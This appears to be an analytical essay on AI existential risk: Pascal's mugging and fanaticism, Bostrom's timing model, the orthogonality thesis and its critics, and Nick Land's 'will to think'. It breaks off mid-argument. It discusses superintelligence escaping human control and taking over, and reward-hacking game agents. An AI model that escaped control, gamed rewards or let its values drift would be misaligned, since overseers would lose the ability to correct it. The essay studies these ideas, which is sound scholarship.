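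Even the value that Thorstad calls modest is large by the standards of public spending. Ten billion people living for a century have a trillion years of life in total. If the risk is the same in every century, cutting this century's total risk by 10% is worth a tenth of that, or 100 billion years of life. At Thorstad's own benchmark of $100 per year of life, the cut would be worth up to $10 trillion. *High risk, low reward* allows that some measures against existential risk may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today, and Thorstad has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

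## Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Bostrom doesn't ask readers to be confident of his largest figure, 10^52 future lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* he gives the figure only a 1% chance of being correct. He then imagines cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^−9 × 10^−9 × 10^−2 = 10^−20:

10^52 lives × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

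Bostrom says that the cut in risk is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. Readers who repeated the calculation found that this figure understated his result by a factor of ten billion.

The slip doesn't change his conclusion, which is partly why critics worry. Someone could lower their credence in the 10^52 figure from 1% to 10^−32, and the cut in risk would still be worth one life. If the stake is large enough, almost no amount of doubt can outweigh it. Philosophers call the willingness to pursue tiny chances of enormous value "fanaticism".

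### Pascal's mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A common reply is that other possible gods might punish the same belief, and that infinite rewards and punishments cancel out. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky recreated the problem without infinite rewards or punishments. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars.

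The arrows are shorthand for repeated powers. 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. A fourth arrow makes the number incomparably larger again, yet a short computer program can define it. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives a hypothesis a prior probability of roughly 2^−n, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. When the mugger adds an arrow, the program grows by a few bits, so the probability falls by a modest factor, while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger one.

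Most people would laugh and walk away. Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to calculate every probability would pay, and might give such threats more weight than the fate of the Earth. He had no satisfactory solution, though he said he would rather question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, rewrote the problem as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal maximises expected value, measured in happy days of life, and thinks that twice as many days are always twice as good. The mugger claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and will keep any promise he makes, at one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16). Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days for it:

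10^18 days × 10^−16 − 1 day = 99 days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

### What each repair costs

Pascal gives a better answer earlier in the dialogue. He puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in 1,000, but when the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, Pascal says that so large a payment is much less likely. Baumann (2009) points out that the mugger names his final reward only after Pascal has fixed the probability. Pascal could instead let the probability depend on the promise. If it falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a larger promise never makes the deal better.

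The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for such a prior. In a world with 3↑↑↑↑3 people, very few can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so you should think it correspondingly unlikely that you are one of them. But Yudkowsky saw that someone with this prior could never accept that she had such influence, whatever she observed. Even if the mugger split the sky open, she would still have to think it more likely that she was hallucinating. The same prior would also apply to Bostrom's argument. With 10^52 future lives, there are about 10^42 for each person now alive, and reducing the probability that we can affect them in that proportion would bring their expected value down to an ordinary size. But the prior would require us to be almost certain that we don't live near the start of a very long history, however good the evidence that we do.

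Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed a correction to the estimate of how much good an action does. Most actions do a moderate amount of good, so a rough calculation that one of them does vastly more is probably mistaken and should move us only a little from that prior. Suppose that the good done by different actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the error in an estimate X follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. Bayes' rule then gives an adjusted estimate of:

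X ÷ (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. If the error is as large as the estimate, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 1,000 becomes 0.001. A mugger who makes a bigger but equally unsupported claim therefore weakens his case. The result depends on assuming a bell curve, under which extremely good actions are almost impossible. If a few actions do thousands of times as much good as the typical one, the correction should be smaller. Karnofsky accepts that a charity working on existential risk could pass his test if it had strong evidence that its work would make a difference.

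One could also ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad cites proposals of about 10^−5 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10^−6 from the mathematician Émile Borel and 5 × 10^−16 from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Under any of these thresholds, Pascal would ignore Bostrom's mugger, since his credence in the offer is only 10^−16. But small risks add up. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million could accept ten thousand separate risks of one in two million, and so face a total risk of about 0.5%. She could avoid this by assessing the risks together, but then her decision would depend on how she groups them.

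The last repair puts a ceiling on value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a future with a hundred billion happy and free people at any time, at peace on a restored Earth. Few of us would trade a guarantee of that future for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Suppose that N lives are worth N ÷ (N + 10^10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Bostrom's 10^−20 cut in existential risk is then worth at most 10^−20. Saving one life in a world of ten billion is worth about 2.5 × 10^−11, more than two billion times as much.

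This stops the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue, but it makes the value of saving a life today depend on how many people lived in ancient societies or live on distant planets. If there are enough of these people, any change we can make is so small that the curve is practically straight, and we should choose much as we would without a ceiling. A floor on how bad things can get is harder to accept than a ceiling, because a world of extreme suffering seems many times worse if it contains ten times as many victims. Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, so a ceiling without a floor would not stop him.

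### When the probability is not tiny

Many defenders reply that AI risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging because its probability is not tiny. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord gives unaligned AI about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and Carlsmith's revised estimate was above 10%. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* says that people misapply the term to any high-stakes case, whatever its probability, and compares work on existential risk to voting in an election. Yudkowsky agrees that people should not defend such work by appealing to low probabilities of large effects, and he thinks some of it has at least a moderate chance of success.

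If the estimates are right, the danger is large, but a donor also needs to know how much her money would reduce it. In a passage Thorstad quotes, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-directed spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. They note that it is sensible to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries a one in a million risk of death. But Shivani, the donor in their example, has only $10,000. Her share of that chance is one in ten billion, which is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds but above Monton's.

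The comparison with voting shows why her tiny share need not make her the victim of a mugging. If 100,000 donors each give $10,000, they raise the full $1 billion and together have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. But if 100,000 people each hand the mugger a wallet, the chance that he has magic powers is still 10^−16. The donors' small probabilities add up to a larger one, but the victims' do not, because they all depend on the same extremely unlikely fact.

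We can also count only the eight billion people now alive. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, the $1 billion would save 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each, compared with about $3,500 for malaria nets. Cutting the risk by about 1 in 28,000, only a few times more than the lower bound, would make the spending as cost-effective as malaria nets and justify it without any appeal to 10^52 lives. It is uncertain whether $1 billion can achieve that, and a 10% estimate of the danger doesn't settle the question.

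### The nontrivial probability gambit

Those who do appeal to the distant future often answer Thorstad as Yetter-Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog did, by giving a doubtful claim a modest probability and arguing that the stakes are large enough for that probability to support their conclusion. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)*.

Thorstad objects that anyone could make the same argument with a possibility of their own. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he might give it a probability below 10^−100. If naming a possibility were enough to give it a 1% probability, this one would count heavily against saving humanity. Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he had already allowed for opposite possibilities that cancel out, and that the carols are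 far less credible than the time of perils. That is surely right, but it is a judgement about plausibility, and Thorstad wants defenders to argue for such judgements.

Thorstad adds that defenders use the gambit again for the claim that fanaticism itself is correct, and he doubts that an argument could still succeed after a dozen uses. Whether it could depends on the starting figure. Each use at 1% divides the expected lives by 100, so a dozen would reduce Bostrom's 10^30 lives to a million. Shivani's gift began at 10^5 expected lives, compared with three for malaria nets. Two uses would reduce it to 10 lives, still more than the nets, but a third would reduce it to 0.1.

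Repeated use also weakens the reply that the probabilities are not tiny. If $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and the vast benefit depends on six further claims that each have a 1% chance of being true, the combined probability is 10^−17, below even Monton's threshold. The figure would be higher if some of the claims made others more likely. A 10% risk from AI doesn't remove the problem, because the doubt is about what humanity would gain by surviving. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that very high stakes can override most competing duties. That argument requires work on the long future to be much better than the alternatives, so the combined probability would have to be even higher.

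### Futures between catastrophe and success

Forethought's paper accepts that the long-term future matters most but rejects maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, with b for doing nothing special and x for the action:

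gain = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving futures better. Maxipok attends only to the first. Suppose that terrorists with engineered diseases pose a 1% risk of extinction, and that a strong world government would remove it. The government would also be more authoritarian and permit less diversity, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% for ever. If K_b is 1, the gain is:

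(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.04

Maxipok recommends the world government even though it makes the expected future worse, because a 5% loss is too small to count as the "drastic" curtailment in Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

Bostrom anticipated this difficulty, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. He thought that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. Forethought's paper gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. A society could also divide the stars between groups with different values, so that only part of its resources did much good. It's hard to see what would make all these futures approach the same high value.

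Defenders of maxipok might say instead that only catastrophes have lasting effects. The paper replies that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking the copies against the originals, and that settlers might be able to defend a star system against much stronger attackers. It argues that some permanent arrangement is at least as likely this century as extinction. These claims are speculative, and the second term in the formula is small if such arrangements last only a few centuries. But Bostrom already counts a permanent world government that blocks technology as a possible catastrophe, so he can't easily deny that institutions might last.

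The revision keeps Bostrom's impartial concern for all future people and his use of expected value. It drops the division of outcomes into catastrophe and success, and with it the claim that preventing catastrophe should be the sole priority. The problem of fanaticism remains, because a small chance of slightly improving an astronomically large future can also have enormous expected value.

### The interests of people now alive

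Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves future generations out of the calculation. He takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If all goes well, it could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if:

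(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be 33%. If an AI that spared humanity had a 10% chance of providing the 1,400 years and otherwise left the 40 unchanged, it would offer an average of 176 years, and the threshold would be 77%.

Waiting may be better than launching at once, because research can make the machine safer. In Bostrom's basic model, people should wait until a little more delay would no longer reduce AI risk enough to make up for the deaths that occur meanwhile. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, they should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and about eight months if it starts at 20%. Caring less about distant years lengthens the wait in this model, while giving priority to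 the old and sick shortens it. In another model, safety research advances fastest just after the machine exists, and the best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

His earlier calculation leads to a very different conclusion. With 10^16 future lives at stake, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 10^14 lives. At the present rate of about 62 million deaths a year, it would take about 1.6 million years for that many people to die. On that view, even a very long delay is justified if it makes the launch slightly safer.

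Bostrom hasn't withdrawn the earlier argument. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on LessWrong, he writes that he had planned to include an impersonal analysis too, but left it out for length and might never do it. In the comments, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. The paper still uses credences and expected value, and still considers the possibility that AI kills everyone, but it leaves out people not yet born and so doesn't need tiny probabilities or astronomical numbers. However, its simple model allows only two outcomes for those who launch superintelligence, death or a much longer life, and a launch that left most people alive under permanent oppression would fit neither.

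## Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

The rest of the case, about what an advanced machine would do, starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence places almost no limits on final goals. If high intelligence led to good goals instead, a superintelligence might treat people well whatever its designers did. Some philosophers argue that a machine clever enough to escape human control would also be clever enough to question its goals. Others argue that it would discover moral truths and act on them.

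### Three readings of the thesis

People who argue about orthogonality often have different claims in mind. The weakest is that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible. A stronger claim is that it would be no harder to build than a superintelligence with other goals. The strongest is that the methods companies use are likely to produce a superintelligence with goals like this, or at least goals nobody wanted it to have.

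Bostrom officially defends only the claim about possibility. In a footnote he adds that even engineers who knew how to build a superintelligence might not find it easy to give it a chosen goal. Elsewhere in the paper he goes further, writing that it would be easier to build an AI that only counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. *General purpose intelligence* claims that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with any goal, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

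The risk argument requires harmful goals to be reasonably likely, not just possible, though they needn't be as likely as every other goal. All the air in a room could collect in one corner, but this is so unlikely that nobody plans for it. It also isn't enough for a kind machine and a paperclip maximiser to be equally easy to build on purpose, because companies would then build the kind one. The danger comes from goals that developers did not choose or cannot check. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the premise as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee it any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires a claim about how often actual training produces harmful goals.

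The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, offers some evidence from AI training. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, which scores a system's behaviour, and the system learns to raise its score. This works for almost any reward function, provided that rewards are not too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by circling endlessly instead of playing the game as intended, and their skill did not lead them to a more sensible goal. Dung admits that nobody knows whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from any reward function. If only certain goals allow a system to learn that much, intelligence would restrict which goals it can have.

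*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the paperclip scenario is unrealistic because intelligence and values develop together. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. One could say something similar of language models, since the human writing they learn from contains values as well as facts. *Value Portrait* (2025) measured the values of 44 language models and found that most prioritized benevolence, security and self-direction. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such research, reports that larger models generally come closer to desirable human values, but that models can display different values when a prompt gives them a different profile.

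These findings are a reason to think that language models start out closer to human values than a paperclip maximiser would. They don't show that intelligence is the cause, because companies also train their models to give acceptable answers. And a model's answers to questions about values may not predict what it would do if it had a lot of power.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

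The philosophers Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but that they use "intelligence" in different senses. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is a greater degree of the kind humans have and includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a fixed goal. If they are right, the argument fails because "intelligence" changes meaning partway through, as "light" does in this argument: feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark.

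Müller and Cannon argue that instrumental intelligence alone would not make a machine dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to work out that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep redefining the problem as the battle changes. A dangerous machine would have to think like the general. They see no reason why a machine that could conclude that killing all humans would help it win would be unable to conclude that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

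Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. To escape human control, a machine must be able to step outside its task and consider whatever bears on it.
2. A machine that can do this can also reflect on its final goal.
3. A machine that can reflect on its final goal will give up a goal that isn't worth having.
4. So a machine that can escape human control will not go on pursuing such a goal.

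The first two steps are plausible, but the conclusion depends on the claim that reflection leads a machine to give up bad goals. Müller and Cannon support this mainly by pointing out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. That shows that minds can change in this way, but it doesn't show that every superintelligence would. Their own example also fits the opposite view, because the general who may decide to lose a battle does so to win the war and never asks whether the war is worth winning.

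Müller and Cannon could answer that the burden of proof lies with those who predict disaster. But a risk requires only that a machine might escape control and might keep a harmful goal. Most people who worry about AI neither need nor believe the stronger premise that a superintelligence *would* be out of control.

### Knowing a reason without acting on it

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it currently has. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will almost always be the one it already has.

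There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal will result in more paperclips.

Häggström similarly explains why some thoughts seem closed to the machine. A superintelligence can consider any claim that people can, but it will accept only those it finds true. For example, the claim that killing all humans has "negative utility" could mean that the machine would win fewer games of Go. In that sense the claim may be false, and a more intelligent machine is more likely to reject it. If the claim instead means that the world would contain less pleasure relative to suffering, the machine can agree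 and still not care.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been more like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals, which is part of what the two sides dispute. His reply shows that such a machine is a coherent idea and that knowledge alone need not change its goal, but not that training would produce anything so single-minded. A system with many conflicting tendencies might, like people, change much more when it reflected on them.

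Even if a machine did revise its goals, the changes need not be good for us. People have general intelligence and reflect on their lives, yet some devote themselves to mathematics and others to conquest. Two nationalists from rival countries could both become far more intelligent without either coming to prefer the other's country. When people reflect on their goals, they often weigh some of their desires against others, so a machine that started with different desires might reach different conclusions. A machine that revised its goals would also be harder to predict than one that kept them. And it might be capable of moral reflection but start only after it had done the damage.

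If Müller and Cannon are right about the two senses of intelligence, one argument for existential risk is invalid, but that alone doesn't lower the probability of disaster. They accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and that some other argument for existential risk may be sound. The risk would fall only if reflection usually led machines to safe goals before they became powerful.

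### If there are moral facts

Häggström's reply treats the machine's own goal as its only standard. Moral realists believe there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants or thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares these truths to mathematical ones, which a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all confirm by checking the same proof. If morality is like this, a superintelligence might discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong, whatever its designers had told it to do.

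The philosopher John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, breaks the objection into steps. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs will be, including its moral beliefs. An agent with accurate moral beliefs will have a motive to act on them, and those beliefs rule out certain goals. So the more intelligent the agent, the less likely it is to have one of those goals.

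Danaher thinks the obvious weak point is the claim about motives. David Hume held that beliefs alone never motivate action. Believing a stove is hot makes you pull your hand away only because you also dislike pain. Likewise, believing that killing is wrong would restrain a machine only if it also wanted to avoid doing wrong. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes orthogonality as a narrower counterpart of Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) explains the opposing view, motivational internalism, which holds that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it.

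Morality would therefore restrain every superintelligence only if there are moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels it to act accordingly. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. On those figures alone, the share who favoured both could be anywhere from 7% to 41%. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, which would put the share towards the lower end.

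Dung also argues that internalism would give us little protection even if it were true. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics but feel no motivation to behave well. A strict internalist can accept that such a professor could exist, while denying that he sincerely judges anything to be wrong. She would also deny that a machine sincerely judged killing to be wrong if it announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone. But this description of the machine's state of mind doesn't limit what the machine might do.

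This is a strong answer to anyone who argues from the concept of a moral judgement that a superintelligence would be safe. It is less effective against Peter Railton, whom Dung also discusses. Railton suggests, partly from evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that the abilities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may develop together. If so, it might be hard to remove the second without damaging a system's general intelligence. Dung replies that moral understanding doesn't bring moral motivation with it. But if "responding" to moral considerations includes caring about them, Railton's suggestion is a claim about how minds learn, and only research on learning can settle it. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so his suggestion, if true, would make bad goals less likely without ruling them out.

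Bostrom doesn't want his thesis to depend on Hume, so he gives three ways it could hold even if some beliefs do motivate. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might become highly intelligent without acquiring them. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires. Danaher doubts that other desires would easily outweigh a true moral belief, because such a belief would give the agent a decisive reason to act. He thinks the appeal to alien minds is little more than a restatement of the thesis.

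In a later post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), Danaher took more seriously the possibility that an agent might lack some beliefs. An agent can often get what it wants without true beliefs on every subject, just as evolution might favour a false belief that helps an animal to survive. *The domain of orthogonality*, a post on Less Wrong, objects that a machine could not predict people well unless it understood the morals that guide them. That is probably true, but the machine would only need to know what people believe about right and wrong, in the way that an atheist can predict what a monk will eat on a fast day without believing in God.

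### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Some goals may be impossible for a rational agent to have, whether or not there are moral facts. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He prefers agony on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about time or about how much the agony will hurt, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit concluded that this pattern of concern is irrational.

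Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit is right. Because Bostrom counts only skill at planning and the like as intelligence, he thinks the man could be as intelligent as anyone and still lack some further sensitivity to reasons. Danaher calls this "a dubious definitional game". He thinks that if Parfit's example works, it works because a person with great skill at planning could not remain indifferent to his own future in this way. Bostrom can define intelligence as he does, but his definition doesn't settle whether so much skill at planning can exist without the rest of rationality.

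Suppose the man is due to have a mildly painful operation on Wednesday. On Monday he pays £10 to have an agonising version on Tuesday instead. As the operation begins on Tuesday, he pays another £10 to go back to the original plan. He has lost £20 and gained nothing, much like Omohundro's traveller who drives in circles between three cities. A good planner would foresee this. But on Monday the man doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, so the obvious remedy is to sign a contract that prevents him from changing his mind, which saves him the second £10 but leaves him with the agonising operation.

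A comment in the Less Wrong discussion *John Danaher on the Superintelligent Will* explains why he would not cure himself of the indifference either. On any other day, caring about Tuesdays would serve nothing he wants, and on a Tuesday it would be too late to help with the pain he is in. So planning skill helps him manage his strange preference but gives him no reason to abandon it.

Danaher might still be right that great intelligence and this particular preference could not coexist for long, since the man's wishes keep conflicting. But a paperclip maximiser wants paperclips on Tuesday as much as on Wednesday, so making its wishes consistent would not change its goal. To rule that goal out, one would have to show that paperclips are not worth wanting for their own sake, and that any sufficiently intelligent agent would see this and stop wanting them. Richer theories of rationality may supply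 such a claim, but they face the same questions about motivation as moral realism. Danaher's criticism therefore shows that Bostrom defended his thesis too quickly. It would lower the estimated risk from agents with unstable or conflicting goals more than the risk from those with simple and consistent ones.

### How much risk would remain

Häggström doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, so he thinks it lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe from superintelligent AI would be 20% if intelligence placed no limits on goals, and zero if the Tall Order were true. Someone who gives the Tall Order a probability of 10% should then put the risk at 0.9 × 20% = 18%, and someone who gives it 40% should put the risk at 12%. To get below 2%, she would have to be more than 90% confident that three disputed philosophical claims are all true.

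Even if moral insight would make an AI good at some higher level of intelligence, the AI could do irreversible harm before reaching that level. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, by having superior ability in a few strategically important fields.

The calculation also assumes that the true morality favours our survival. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that only pleasure matters. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reason to turn all available matter, including our brains, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure. (He suggests setting aside the Milky Way for people and giving the rest of the universe to pleasure.) Suppose there is a one in four chance that the moral truth requires human extinction. At a credence of 40% in the Tall Order, the risk of extinction is:

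0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 25% = 22%

This is higher than the original 20%. A committed realist could reply that we ought not to resist such an outcome, though few people who hope for a moral superintelligence have that outcome in mind. On Bostrom's definition, it might not count as an existential catastrophe, since something of great value would replace us.

Danaher concluded in 2014 that the philosophical objections are too uncertain to rely on, and that people should proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true. He had earlier pointed out that refuting the thesis would not remove the danger. If intelligence leads all minds to the same final goals, the danger depends on what those goals are. They might be moral, but the philosopher Nick Land expects intelligent minds to seek more intelligence. Reflection might also show that no goal is worth more than any other, and a machine that reached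 that conclusion could do almost anything.

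## Nick Land's claim that intelligence comes to want more intelligence

Bostrom and Omohundro treat survival, resources and self-improvement as means to whatever end a machine happens to have. The British philosopher Nick Land thinks they are the only ends that intelligence ever develops. On his view, a superintelligence would want to become still more intelligent, and the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is confused.

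In *Escape Velocities*, Williams (2013) calls Land the key figure in discussions of accelerationism, a group of theories holding that capitalism should be pushed through its own limits instead of restrained. Land wrote about AI in short essays on his blog, Xenosystems, where he also wrote about neoreaction, a loose political movement opposed to democracy and egalitarianism. His politics and his view of AI both draw on the belief that competition decides what survives.

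### Means that turn into ends

In "Against Orthogonality", Land accepts that almost any goal would give a machine Omohundro's drives. But he claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", because "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". On this view, final goals began as means to other ends and grew until creatures pursued them for their own sake. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, who quotes the passage in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, finds this plausible, since love, loyalty and justice may all have begun as adaptations that helped people pass on their genes.

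Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, goes through Land's essays one by one in *Book Review Xenosystems*. In "What is Intelligence?", Land defines intelligence as the local reduction of entropy, or disorder. An intelligent system adjusts its behaviour in response to the results, which keeps it in a state that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Bostrom treats intelligence as a skill that needs a goal from outside, whereas Land treats it as a process that maintains and extends itself. But Land's definition doesn't exclude a paperclip maximiser, because a solar system full of paperclips would be an extremely improbable arrangement of matter, and a machine would have to correct its behaviour many times to produce it.

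Land argues against such a machine in "Stupid Monsters". He says an advanced mind acts on itself whenever it thinks, so it would examine what it wants as well as how to get it. He cites two failed attempts to fix the goals of a thinking creature in advance. Evolution did not make people want as many copies of their genes as possible, and Moses had little more success with his commandments. Taylor notes that Yudkowsky also cites evolution's failure, as evidence that people will find it hard to give an AI the goals they intend. The example supports Yudkowsky's conclusion better than Land's. It shows that a mind can end up with goals its maker didn't choose, but people who don't try to spread their genes don't usually devote themselves to becoming more intelligent.

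### The will to think

Land's "will to think" is the desire to think better, including about one's own values, even if that changes them. He holds that no mind becomes highly intelligent without it: "If it cannot make itself wanted (practically desirable), it cannot make itself at all." This is true in one sense, because a machine that never chose to improve its thinking would not become highly intelligent. But a machine could choose to improve its thinking in order to make more paperclips.

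To argue that nothing should overrule the desire for more intelligence, Land adapts a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the usual version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he opposes killing and can foresee that the pill would lead him to kill. Land's pill would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence, but it might also change his values in ways that nobody could predict without taking it. Land thinks Gandhi should take it. If Gandhi refused in order to protect his present values, he would be trusting something more than intelligence, and Land thinks nobody can defend doing that without relying on intelligence.

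But Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out which changes to his values he would consider improvements. He can also rely on his own reasoning without trusting the mind the pill would produce, just as a judge can trust her own reasoning without handing her cases to a cleverer stranger whose loyalties she doesn't know.

Land adds that we can't agree to consider the question without already siding with thought. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a self-described polemic against Land, warns of what happens when a position "immunizes itself against reasons". That is a fair worry about this part of his case. Thinking about one question doesn't commit anyone to valuing thought above everything else.

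Urbanomic's *Artificial Will*, a book chapter that applies Nietzsche to AI, reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of willing itself. It uses Nietzsche's phrase "will to power" for the pursuit of whatever helps an agent achieve its ends, such as resources, creativity and better thinking. The chapter argues that nobody can will anything without also willing such means, and concludes that acquiring means is the true end of intelligence. It opposes Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as philosophers such as Reza Negarestani, who holds that a true intelligence must be able to reshape its own goals indefinitely. It argues that both sides wrongly assume we can't infer what an intelligence will ultimately aim at from what intelligence is.

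Even if more intelligence is a means to every goal, it doesn't follow that minds will come to want it as a final goal. Everyone who flies to another city has to pass through an airport, but few people fly in order to visit the airport. The conclusion would require some process that favours minds that pursue intelligence for its own sake. Land points to such a process when he asks whether minds that put thought first will defeat minds that restrain it.

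### When the picture of the world changes

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the sequel to her review, Taylor takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Land's. Yudkowsky's strong version of orthogonality holds that giving an intelligent agent a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The "diagonality thesis", Taylor's reconstruction of Land's view, holds that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects both and calls the relation between intelligence and values "oblique", because she thinks greater intelligence changes an agent's values but doesn't give every agent the same ones.

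Taylor's most important argument is about an agent's ontology, its picture of what exists. We think of a paperclip as a piece of bent wire, but a machine that describes the world in terms of quantum fields must decide which arrangements of those fields count as paperclips, and whether a half-melted or simulated one counts. She suggests that paperclips make most sense as a goal at roughly the human level of intelligence and are a less natural goal above it. She knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into a new picture of the world.

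She also argues that beliefs and values are hard to tell apart, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose Ann and Ben are deciding whether to carry umbrellas. Ann gives rain a probability of 1/2. Ben gives it 2/3, but he cares half as much as she does about everything that happens on a rainy day.

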